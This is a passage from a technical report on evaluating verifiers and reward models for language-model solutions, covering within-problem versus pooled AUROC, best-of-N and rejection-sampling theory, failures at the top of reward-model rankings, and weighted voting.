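For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, the rates were 66.0% and 22.3%, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. Across five models and four benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and was mostly around 0.7. The signal was the best of six in 15 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations. However, it requires the generator to write roughly the last quarter of every solution twice.

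Trained predictors can also rank solutions within a problem, at least on data like their training data. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write up to ten programs per problem and tested several ways of predicting whether a program would pass its tests. For gpt-oss-20b, the trained methods had within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78 when the training and test programs were in the same programming language. When the programming language changed, within-problem AUROCs were 0.58 to 0.64 across all methods and both models, while pooled AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81. The methods' ability to recognise hard problems carried over to the new language better than their ability to recognise bad programs.

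A smaller experiment suggests that some of this information is available early. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) trained a probe on the internal states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic questions. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. With only 73 such pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points even if the pairs are independent. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive, partly because the model rarely got those problems wrong.

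Averages can also hide signals that exist on only a few problems. In a follow-up analysis, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of them had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. In two of these three problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning. The three problems accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures.

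In agent runs, the signal gets stronger as the run goes on and is weaker for more capable models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so that runs ending early couldn't distort the comparison. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Across the 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so the link with ability is only a correlation, but a value model tested on a weak generator may look better than it will on a strong one.

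### Measuring within-problem AUROC

To measure ranking one problem at a time, an evaluator samples several solutions to each problem from one generator, labels them with the answer checker and scores them with the value model. For each problem with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, the evaluator computes the AUROC from that problem's correct-incorrect pairs, then averages over these problems. Several details of this procedure can change the result.

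**Problems with only one kind of outcome.** A problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect has no pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to compare, so it is left out of the average. If the success probability is $q$, then $r$ independent samples include both outcomes with probability $1-q^r-(1-q)^r$. At $q=0.95$, this is 34% for 8 samples and 81% for 32. Taking more samples per problem therefore adds more of the easy and hard problems to the average.

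Zhou and colleagues had to drop the combinations of model and question in which the model always or never solved the question, leaving 865 of 1,290. They also checked how well the logit gap ranks whole questions, by measuring how often the question with the higher average score had the higher success rate. The proportion was 0.740 on all combinations and 0.666 on the 865, compared with a within-question AUROC of 0.615. The interval for the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 included zero. Part of the apparent advantage in ranking questions therefore came from including questions that the models always or never solved, so a fair comparison has to use the same questions for both measures.

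**Weights.** An average can weight each problem equally or each pair equally. With 256 solutions per problem, a problem with 128 correct solutions has 16,384 pairs and one with 250 has 1,500, so weighting pairs equally gives more weight to problems with success rates near 50%. For the logit gap, Zhou and colleagues report 0.615 with equal weight per question and 0.583 with equal weight per pair. Decomposing pooled AUROC requires equal weight per pair. Equal weight per problem is closer to how benchmarks report accuracy, but a problem with a single incorrect solution, whose AUROC is very noisy, then counts as much as one with a hundred.

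**The leave-one-out artefact.** Researchers often estimate a problem's difficulty separately for each solution, using only the other solutions' labels, so that a solution's label doesn't help to predict itself. Within a problem, this ranks every incorrect solution above every correct one. If $s$ of $k$ solutions are correct, a correct solution scores $(s-1)/(k-1)$ and an incorrect one scores $s/(k-1)$. With 6 correct solutions out of 10, the correct ones score 5/9 and the incorrect ones score 6/9. The within-problem AUROC is exactly 0, although the score contains no information about individual solutions beyond their own missing labels. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this by using leave-one-out rates for the pooled figure and the ordinary average for the within-task figure, which is then 0.5, as it should be for a score that is the same for every solution to a problem.

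**The direction of the score.** It isn't always obvious whether a high value of a signal such as entropy should indicate a correct or an incorrect solution. Some evaluators use the labels to pick whichever direction gives the higher AUROC. With few solutions per problem, this makes even random scores look informative. For example, if four correct and four incorrect solutions to a problem are scored at random, the expected AUROC is 0.5, but picking the direction this way raises it to 0.675.

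Chi found that entropy at the final token had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 with the direction chosen from the labels, but 0.47 to 0.48 with a fixed direction. Reversing the score for all solutions would raise an AUROC of 0.47 to only 0.53, so most of the apparent signal presumably came from choosing the direction separately for small groups of solutions. Fixing the direction beforehand or choosing it on separate data avoids this problem. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), a reanalysis of published confidence scores, rules out choosing any direction by AUROC.

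**Uncertainty.** Solutions to the same problem aren't independent evidence of how a verifier will do on new problems. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data, should therefore draw whole problems with all their solutions. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 is computed from 1,024 solutions, but these come from only 128 problems, so the interval is wide, from 0.735 to 0.919. To compare two verifiers, Campos and colleagues score both on the same redrawn problems and calculate the difference.

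A permutation test asks whether a within-problem AUROC could have arisen by chance. It shuffles the labels inside each problem, which keeps the number of correct solutions there unchanged, and recomputes the AUROC many times. Without ties and with equal weight per pair, the standard deviation of the shuffled values is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j a_jb_j(a_j+b_j+1)/12}}{\sum_j a_jb_j}.$$

For 50 problems with four correct and four incorrect solutions each, the average per-problem AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.031 around 0.5. A measured average of 0.55 would be within the normal range for random scores, so it wouldn't be enough to distinguish a weak signal from none.

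When repeated sampling takes too much compute and each problem has only one solution, a researcher can still test whether a verifier improves on a prediction from the problem alone. Bulut built such a baseline from the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, simple counts of its text and the identity of the generator. Its AUROC was 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding 15 features of the solution's first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change, −0.05 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit. The method also depends on how good the baseline is, because a verifier that only estimates difficulty better than the baseline will appear to have learned something about the solution.

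### When pooled AUROC is the right measure

Some decisions do compare different problems. Examples are abstention and routing, which sends some problems to a stronger, more expensive model and leaves the rest to a cheap one. Knowing which problems are hard helps with both, so a metric for these decisions should reward that knowledge, as pooled AUROC does. The value model that can't improve best-of-N at all is excellent for abstention. In the collection with success rates of 95% and 5%, a system that returns only the answers with a score of 0.95 is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% if it answers everything.

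For abstention, the evaluation should use the answers that the system would return, usually one per problem. Every pair then compares answers to different problems, as the abstention decision requires. The mix of easy and hard problems should also match the mix in deployment, since pooled AUROC can rise from 0.7 to 0.95 just because the problems vary more in difficulty.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the practical difference by replaying recorded agent runs under a fixed token budget. Ranking tasks by estimated difficulty and token use solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. Abandoning runs that looked likely to fail didn't help, because the early predictors had within-task AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. In simulations on one collection, abandoning runs became worthwhile only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

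Within-problem AUROC is the right measure for choosing among solutions to one problem. It is still an imperfect guide to best-of-N, because AUROC counts every correct–incorrect pair equally, while best-of-N depends only on which solution ranks first.

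## Choosing one answer from many: the top of the ranking

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N solutions, so it depends only on the order of the scores within each problem. Calibration therefore does not affect the choice, though it matters to anyone who reads the winner's score as a probability. Within-problem AUROC summarises the order well when N is small, but as N grows, the result depends increasingly on the top of the ranking.

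### From two solutions to many

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the accuracy of best-of-N on a single problem in *ROC-n-reroll*. It depends only on the generator's success probability on that problem, $\pi$, and the verifier's ROC curve for its solutions, $T(F)$, which gives the true positive rate at false positive rate $F$.

Start with N = 2. Both solutions are correct with probability $\pi^2$, and then the choice between them doesn't matter. Exactly one is correct with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$, and the correct one then wins with a probability equal to the AUROC. So

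$$\text{accuracy}_2=\pi^2+2\pi(1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}.$$

The accuracy gain from best-of-2 over a single solution is $\pi(1-\pi)(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$, where $\pi$ is the problem's success rate. This is zero for random scores and $\pi(1-\pi)$ for a perfect verifier. Each problem's AUROC therefore affects benchmark accuracy in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$. Averaging within-problem AUROC with equal weight on every correct–incorrect pair gives the problems these same weights, so this average and the success rates together determine best-of-2 accuracy exactly.

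For larger N, it is easier to calculate the probability of failure. Best-of-N fails when an incorrect solution outscores all the others. Pick one of the N solutions. It is incorrect with probability $1-\pi$. If it is, set the acceptance threshold at its score. The false positive rate $F$ at that threshold is the share of incorrect solutions that score higher, and for a randomly drawn incorrect solution this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Another solution scores below the threshold with probability

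$$\psi(F)=(1-\pi)(1-F)+\pi\bigl(1-T(F)\bigr),$$

and all $N-1$ others do so with probability $\psi(F)^{N-1}$. Since any of the N solutions could be the incorrect winner,

$$\text{accuracy}_N=1-(1-\pi)\,N\int_0^1\psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF.$$

For N = 2, the integral reduces to the AUROC formula. When N is large, $\psi(F)^{N-1}$ is close to zero except where $\psi(F)$ is close to 1, which is the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve, where the threshold is so high that few solutions pass it. In the limit, only the slope of the curve at the origin matters. If $T(0)=0$ and the curve is smooth there,

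$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\text{accuracy}_N=\frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi+1-\pi}.$$

This is the precision at the top, the fraction of the very highest-scoring solutions that are correct. The odds that such a solution is correct equal the slope times the generator's odds of success, $\pi/(1-\pi)$. If some correct solutions score above every incorrect one, so that $T(0)>0$, the limit is 1.

### Two verifiers with the same AUROC

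Suppose the generator solves a problem 20% of the time, and two verifiers each score every solution either high or low. The lenient verifier gives a high score to 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. The strict verifier gives a high score to 62% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. Ties are broken at random. Each ROC curve consists of two straight segments, which meet at (0.2, 0.8) for the lenient verifier and (0.02, 0.62) for the strict one. The area under such a curve is $(1+t-f)/2$, where $(f,t)$ is the point where the segments meet, so both verifiers have an area of 0.8.

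Best-of-N returns a high-scoring solution unless all N solutions have low scores. If a share $s$ of all solutions score high, and the high and low groups have precisions $q_\text{high}$ and $q_\text{low}$, then

$$\text{accuracy}_N=\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)q_\text{high}+(1-s)^N q_\text{low}.$$

For the lenient verifier, $s=0.32$, $q_\text{high}=0.5$ and $q_\text{low}=0.059$. For the strict one, $s=0.14$, $q_\text{high}=0.886$ and $q_\text{low}=0.088$.

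| Solutions sampled | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.647 |
| 16 | 0.499 | 0.814 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.886 |

The two verifiers are equally good at N = 2, but at N = 64 one reaches 50% and the other 89%. Their slopes at the origin are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.62/0.02 = 31. Multiplying these slopes by the generator's odds of 1 to 4 gives limiting odds of 4 to 4 and 31 to 4.

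On a harder problem, the same slope gives a lower chance that the top-ranked answer is correct. If the generator succeeded only 2% of the time and the strict verifier kept its ROC curve, the limiting odds would be 31 to 49, a probability of 39%. Reaching 89% would take a slope of about 380.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an equivalent formula for scores grouped into bins and compared best-of-N with picking at random among all accepted solutions. As N grows, the accuracy of random picking approaches the average precision of the accepted solutions, while that of best-of-N approaches the precision of the top bin. The verifier determines which is higher. With the combined score from Weaver, an ensemble of reward models and language-model judges, top-score selection reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it reached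 only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge. These comparisons change the source of the scores along with the selection rule, so they can't isolate the effect of taking the top score. They show that a verifier whose top-scored solutions are usually correct on one benchmark can often give its top score to wrong solutions on another.

### Stopping at the first good solution

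Rejection sampling generates solutions one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. Its accuracy is the precision of the accepted solutions, and the average number of solutions it needs is the reciprocal of the acceptance rate:

$$C=\frac{1}{T\pi+F(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{T\pi}{T\pi+F(1-\pi)}=C\,\pi\,T.$$

With the lenient verifier, accepting only high-scoring solutions takes 3.1 solutions on average and gives 50% accuracy. With the strict verifier, it takes 7.1 on average and gives 89%. Best-of-N with the strict verifier reaches only 65% with 8 solutions and needs several dozen to come close to 89%.

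Rejection sampling uses less compute because it stops as soon as it finds a good solution, while best-of-N always generates N solutions. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of solutions whenever the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right.

The proof compares the two methods' false positive rates. An incorrect solution wins best-of-N if it beats the top score among the other $N-1$, so that top score acts as a threshold. On average, a share $1/N$ of all solutions would pass this threshold, but the share varies from batch to batch. Rejection sampling that also draws $N$ solutions on average uses a fixed threshold that exactly $1/N$ of solutions pass. In both methods, the error rate is $N(1-\pi)$ times the average false positive rate. With a concave ROC curve, the false positive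 rate is a convex function of the share accepted. By Jensen's inequality, its average over a varying share is at least as large as its value at the average share, so the error rate of best-of-N is at least as high as that of rejection sampling. The two error rates approach the same limit as $N$ grows.

Training against an imperfect verifier may run into the same limit as sampling. Dorner and colleagues consider a generator trained by reinforcement learning to produce solutions that pass the verifier's threshold, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the output of the best generator converges to that of rejection sampling with the same threshold. The theorem concerns the ideal optimum, not what a real training run achieves. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) also compares methods under a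 constraint on how far the selected solutions may depart from the generator's usual output. It favours methods like rejection sampling when the constraint is tight and methods like best-of-N when it is loose.

Rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and a developer controls how much compute it uses only indirectly, through the threshold. It also has a stricter requirement for the scores, which must be reasonably comparable between problems for a single threshold to work well. Otherwise, a problem whose scores are all low may never produce an accepted solution.

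The right threshold can change with the generator too. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on incorrect MATH-500 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger generator's incorrect solutions more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct solutions passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. The shift in scores would affect rejection sampling but not best-of-N, which has no threshold.

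A strict threshold can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an agent resolved 32.5% of issues with a single attempt. Discarding attempts that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### Small budgets do not predict large ones

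Accuracy at N = 2 does not predict the eventual gap of 39 percentage points between the lenient and strict verifiers. Under rejection sampling, their order can even reverse. With an average of two solutions per problem, the threshold must let through some low-scoring solutions, and the lenient verifier reaches 34.1% against the strict verifier's 31.2%. With an average of eight, the strict verifier leads by 89% to 50%.

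Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any best-of-N curve with a limit below 100%, and any number of observed points on it, there are two verifiers that both match those points as closely as desired, but accuracy rises to 100% in the limit with one and falls to zero with the other. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't fall, but it could still rise to 100%.

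They tested the theory on the first GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly. For each question, they generated 1,000 solutions and had a verifier model reason about each one and score it from 0 to 10. From the scores, they estimated the ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of both methods, then simulated the methods by resampling the same 1,000 solutions. The predictions matched the simulations closely, with absolute errors below one percentage point even where the relative errors were noticeable. Because the ROC curves and the simulations used the same solutions, the match confirms the formulas but doesn't test how well an ROC curve from one sample predicts accuracy on another. On one question, different verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged.

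The theorems apply to one problem at a time, so Dorner and colleagues also tested rejection sampling and best-of-N on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets. Qwen3-1.7B generated the solutions, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them. Rejection sampling made at most 25 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as wrong if no solution was accepted. Rejection sampling outperformed best-of-N at low average compute on both datasets, but the gap closed as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at low compute but noticeably differently at higher compute.

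Extrapolation over a short range works better than the theorems suggest. Iyengar fitted a power law to pilots of two to six software-agent attempts per issue and predicted the accuracy of top-score selection among up to 16 attempts with an average error of 1.6 percentage points. A more detailed model, built from estimated score distributions, had an error of 3.3 points. Accuracy at N = 16 still depends on a fairly wide band at the top of the ranking, and a small pilot can sample much of that band. This result does not justify extending a curve from 16 attempts to 1,000.

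### When more solutions make the answer worse

Extra solutions can only help if the verifier is perfect, but with an imperfect verifier, a larger N also makes the batch more likely to contain an incorrect solution that the verifier overrates. Suppose we change the strict verifier so that 1% of all solutions, all incorrect and previously scored low, now outscore everything else. The AUROC falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, and best-of-2 accuracy only from 0.296 to 0.293. But best-of-N accuracy now peaks at 0.70 when N = 18, then falls to 0.47 at N = 64 and 0.07 at N = 256, where a batch nearly always contains one of the overrated solutions.

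Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse such declines by replacing each score with its quantile among solutions to the same problem. A solution at quantile $u=0.99$ outscores 99% of the others. Let $Q(u)$ be the probability that a solution at quantile $u$ is correct. The winner of best-of-N is the largest of N independent quantiles, which has probability density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

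$$\text{accuracy}_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

This quantile identity also holds for averages over problems if $Q$ is averaged the same way. It implies that the winner falls in the top $1/N$ of the ranking with probability at least 63%. At N = 64, the winner has a 47% chance of being in the top 1%.

Gui and colleagues call the behaviour of $Q$ near $u=1$ "tail calibration". The name is misleading in this report's terms, because that behaviour depends on the scores only through their ranks. $Q$ resembles a reliability diagram, but its horizontal axis shows quantiles, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged.

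$Q$ and the ROC curve contain the same information. At any point in the ranking, the odds that a solution is correct equal the slope of the ROC curve at that point times the generator's odds of success. The ROC curve is therefore concave exactly when $Q$ never falls as the score rises. Both papers prove that, in that case, best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows. Accuracy can fall only if, in some part of the ranking, a higher score means a lower chance of being correct.

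Gui and colleagues go further by calculating what one more solution is worth:

$$\text{accuracy}_{N+1}-\text{accuracy}_N=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The new solution changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and then accuracy changes by the difference in $Q$ between their quantiles. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the current winner lies below $u$ and the new solution above it. This factor is largest at $u=N/(N+1)$, so the effect of adding a seventeenth solution depends mostly on how $Q$ changes around the 94th percentile. The accuracy curve therefore can't have more peaks and troughs than $Q$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, so does accuracy, and the best $N$ is the first one at which adding another solution doesn't improve accuracy.

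A fault at the very top of the ranking has little effect on accuracy until N is large. If two verifiers have the same $Q$ except in the top share $\delta$ of the ranking, their accuracies differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this bound is 0.8 percentage points at N = 8, 6 points at N = 64 and 63 points at N = 1,000.

### What kinds of scoring error cause a decline

Gui and colleagues study a simple model in which a solution's score equals its true quality plus a random error. Let quality be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct solution with a score of $s$ must have an error of $s-1$, and an incorrect one an error of $s$. If $p$ is the probability density of the errors, the odds that a solution with this score is correct are

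$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}.$$

Accuracy at large N depends on how the ratio of densities behaves as $s$ grows. With Gaussian errors, very large errors are so rare that the ratio grows without bound. Extreme scores become near-certain evidence of correctness, and accuracy keeps improving, though slowly. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so the ratio levels off at a constant and accuracy plateaus. If $\pi=0.2$ and the errors have a scale of 1, the ratio is $e\approx2.7$ and accuracy plateaus at 40%.

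Heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, include extreme values often enough that an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99. The ratio therefore returns to 1, and an extreme score carries almost no information. For $\pi=0.2$ and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a solution with a score of 3 is correct 42% of the time, compared with 27% for a score of 10 and 21% for a score of 100. As N grows, accuracy rises, peaks and falls back towards that of a single random solution. In examples with $\pi=0.5$, accuracy peaked at N = 5 with one degree of freedom, N = 11 with three, and N = 22 to 24 with five.

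Gaussian errors can do even more damage if their spread depends on quality. If scores vary more for incorrect solutions than for correct ones, most of the highest scores belong to incorrect solutions once there are enough candidates, and accuracy tends to zero in this model. In simulations of this type with a continuous measure of quality, one failing verifier still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

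Gui and colleagues also simulated 54 combinations of error distribution and correlation between score and quality, with N up to 512. Accuracy declined in 24 of them. Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom caused a decline at every correlation tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, the theory predicts an eventual decline, but it hadn't begun by N = 512. Real scoring errors may depend on the solution's quality, so these cases mainly show which features of the top scores to look for. The results also apply to bounded scores, because only ranks matter and an increasing function can map the scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their ranks.

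### How often real reward models fail at the top

To look for declines in practice, Gui and colleagues generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four reward models scored the same solutions, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, none of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

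The one clear failure occurred when Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 solutions without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95% interval: 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of solutions were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average solution. With the questions included, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

Two control experiments cast doubt on missing information as the cause of the failure. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a fixed placeholder but kept the usual conversation format, the top-ranked 1% of solutions were 4.9 points better than average, and the results did not support a decline. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions made the ranking worse, but again the results did not support a decline. The original answer-only test had also changed the reward model's usual conversation format, which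 may have contributed to the failure. With another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, results kept improving up to N = 256 even without the questions. A seemingly harmless change in the input can therefore change what a high score indicates about a solution.

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. It covers five tasks: two sets of general and scientific questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics, Python programming (MBPP+) and instruction following. They evaluated 13 reward models on each task, giving 65 combinations of model and task. The top eighth of the ranking was less accurate than the average response in only six combinations, all on the programming task.

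| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best N | Loss in accuracy from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |

Only Eurus-RM-7B helped before it hurt. With the other three, choosing a response at random would have been better than any use of best-of-N.

These results suggest that failure at the top is uncommon for N up to 32, but they can't rule out faults in the top 1% or 0.1%, which 32 responses per prompt rarely reach. They also concern general-purpose reward models, so value models trained on correctness labels could behave differently.

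In these data, AUROC-like measures would also have detected the problem. Gui and colleagues tested how well two statistics predicted where a limit on N would help. The excess accuracy of the top eighth had an AUROC of 0.983, and rank accuracy, the share of correct–incorrect pairs in the right order, had an AUROC of 0.972. The interval for the difference included zero. Most reward models that failed at the top also ranked poorly overall. Examining the top directly has the advantage of indicating which values of N are at risk.

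### Choosing N from one labelled pool

A developer can estimate the whole best-of-N curve from a single pool of $K$ scored and labelled solutions per problem. Earlier work, including Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues, estimated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing N solutions and averaging the results. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *V-STaR* that this repeated sampling takes a lot of computation and can be noisy, and replaced it with an exact average over all subsets of N solutions from the pool.

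Sort the $K$ solutions from lowest to highest score, and let $c_{(j)}$ be 1 if the solution at position $j$ is correct and 0 if not. This solution wins a subset of size N exactly when the subset contains it and the other $N-1$ members come from the $j-1$ solutions below it. Therefore

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}_N=\frac{1}{\binom KN}\sum_{j=N}^{K}\binom{j-1}{N-1}\,c_{(j)}.$$

In the earlier example, four solutions have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and those at 0.9 and 0.4 are correct. Of the six subsets of size two, the solution at 0.9 ranks first in three, the one at 0.8 in two and the one at 0.4 in one. A correct solution ranks first in four of the six, so the estimate for N = 2 is (3 + 1)/6 = 0.67. If several solutions share a score, replacing each one's label with the group's average label gives the expected result of breaking ties at random.

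The estimate is unbiased for every $N$ up to $K$, but it uses less of the data as $N$ grows. With $K=256$ and $N=64$, the top four solutions to each problem carry 69% of the weight. At $N=256$, only the top solution counts. The pool should therefore contain many problems, and $K$ should be well above the largest $N$ of interest. The formula does not apply when $N$ exceeds $K$, and extending the curve by eye is unsafe, given the results on hidden faults.

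The next check compares how often solutions in the top $1/N$ of the ranking are correct with the rate for the next few positions and for the whole pool. For $N=64$ and $K=256$, the top $1/N$ is the four highest-scoring solutions to each problem. If these four do worse than the positions just below them, accuracy may already have started to fall as $N$ grows, or may do so at a somewhat larger $N$. If they do worse than the pool average, choosing the top-scoring solution at a large $N$ may be worse than choosing at random. Averages over all problems can combine groups whose accuracy peaks at different values of $N$, so it helps to repeat the comparison for easy and hard problems, and for different subjects.

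Picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy introduces a bias, because the highest point on a noisy curve is high partly by luck. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, recommend confidence bands that cover the true accuracy at every N at once, so that the choice is safe however the developer makes it. They found that a common substitute, a bootstrap band that resamples solutions within each question, missed part of the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%). This is only slightly above the intended 5%, but the bootstrap band comes with no guarantee.

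For 100 questions and N up to 64, Sarkar and Baichoo needed 79,133 solutions to guarantee the whole curve to within about three percentage points, and a standard method needs 192,000. One reason is that a rare incorrect solution with a very high score can change the result at the largest N, so any valid method has to generate enough solutions to rule it out. In practice, a large N often adds little. Across 185 sets of scored solutions, the median curve was within about three points of its maximum by N = 10.

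A simpler safeguard is to choose N on half of the problems and check it on the other half, as Gui and colleagues did on PPE. If the top eighth of the ranking was less accurate than average on the first half, they capped N at the value with the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. On the other half, the cap improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points for the six combinations with a bad top end, and by 0.85 points over all 65. The risk depended on the pairing of generator and reward model, so choosing a cap for a new generator requires a new labelled pool.

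## Weighted voting: why the size of a score matters

Best-of-N takes its answer from a single solution and ignores how many others agree with it. Weighted voting counts that agreement by adding up the scores of solutions that give the same answer. A correct ranking is not enough to determine the winner, because two sets of scores that rank the solutions in the same order can produce different winning answers.

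### From counting answers to adding scores

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, groups N solutions by their final answer and returns the answer of the largest group. It uses no verifier, and as N grows it converges to the generator's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Convergence is faster when the most common answer has a larger lead. If that answer has a share $p_1$ of all solutions and a rival has a share $p_k$, a bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) implies that the rival adds at most $e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$ to the chance that the most common answer loses. Getting this term below 5% takes 30 solutions when the shares are 40% and 10%, but 418 when they are 40% and 30%.

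Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer instead of counting the solutions. Suppose three solutions reach answer A with a score of 0.55 each, and one reaches answer B with 0.95. Best-of-N returns B. Majority voting returns A, and so does weighted voting, by 1.65 to 0.95. If we raise every score to the eighth power, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same because the transformation is strictly increasing, but A's total drops to 0.025 and B wins with 0.66. The result switches at a power of about 2. A still wins with squared scores, by 0.9075 to 0.9025, but B wins with cubed scores.

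As the power approaches zero, all positive scores become nearly equal and the rule becomes majority voting, while at a very large power the top score outweighs all the others and the rule becomes best-of-N. Some calibration errors don't affect the result of weighted voting. Dividing every score by ten, for example, divides every total by ten, so the same answer wins. Subtracting a constant from every score can change the winner. If every score drops by 0.5, A loses 1.5 because it has three scores, B loses only 0.5 because it has one, and B wins by 0.45 to 0.15.

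### The best weights when errors are independent

In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived the weights that make the correct answer most likely to win the vote. Their model has $m$ possible answers, all equally likely to be correct beforehand. The generator reaches the correct answer with probability $q$ and each incorrect one with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$. Scores have density $f_1(s)$ among correct solutions and $f_0(s)$ among incorrect ones. Given the true answer, the solution-score pairs are independent of one another.

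If $a$ is the true answer, the solutions that reach $a$ are correct and the rest are incorrect. The probability of the observed answers $a_i$ and scores $s_i$ is then

$$\prod_{i:\,a_i=a} q\,f_1(s_i)\ \prod_{i:\,a_i\neq a}\frac{1-q}{m-1}\,f_0(s_i).$$

Divide this by the product of $\frac{1-q}{m-1}f_0(s_i)$ over all solutions, which is the same for every candidate answer. Only the factors for solutions that reach $a$ remain. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum of weights:

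$$w(s)=\log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}+\log\frac{q(m-1)}{1-q}.$$

The best rule in this model is therefore a weighted vote. If a score $p$ is calibrated among solutions to this particular problem, Bayes' rule gives $\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{f_1}{f_0}$, and the weight simplifies to

$$w=\text{logit}(p)+\log(m-1),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a group of language models with known accuracies, and proves that no other way of combining their answers does better under conditional independence. When all voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and majority voting is optimal. The same applies to repeated solutions from one generator until a verifier distinguishes between them.

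The weight is zero at $p=1/m$, where a solution is no better than a random guess. Below that, the weight is negative, so the solution counts against its own answer. Adding up raw scores can't do this, because even a score of 0.01 adds to the answer's total.

In the example, the log-odds are 0.20 for each solution that reaches A and 2.94 for the one that reaches B. With two possible answers, $\log(m-1)$ is zero and B wins by 2.94 to 0.60, which makes it 91% likely to be right. With five possible answers, each solution's weight rises by $\log 4=1.39$. A then wins by 4.76 to 4.33, with a probability of 60% against 39% for B. Agreement is much better evidence when there are four equally likely wrong answers than when there is only one, because three wrong solutions are less likely to agree by chance. With 1,000 possible answers, weighted voting in this model is close to majority voting, because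 a solution at 0.95 counts only 1.4 times as much as one at 0.55.

### Real wrong answers coincide

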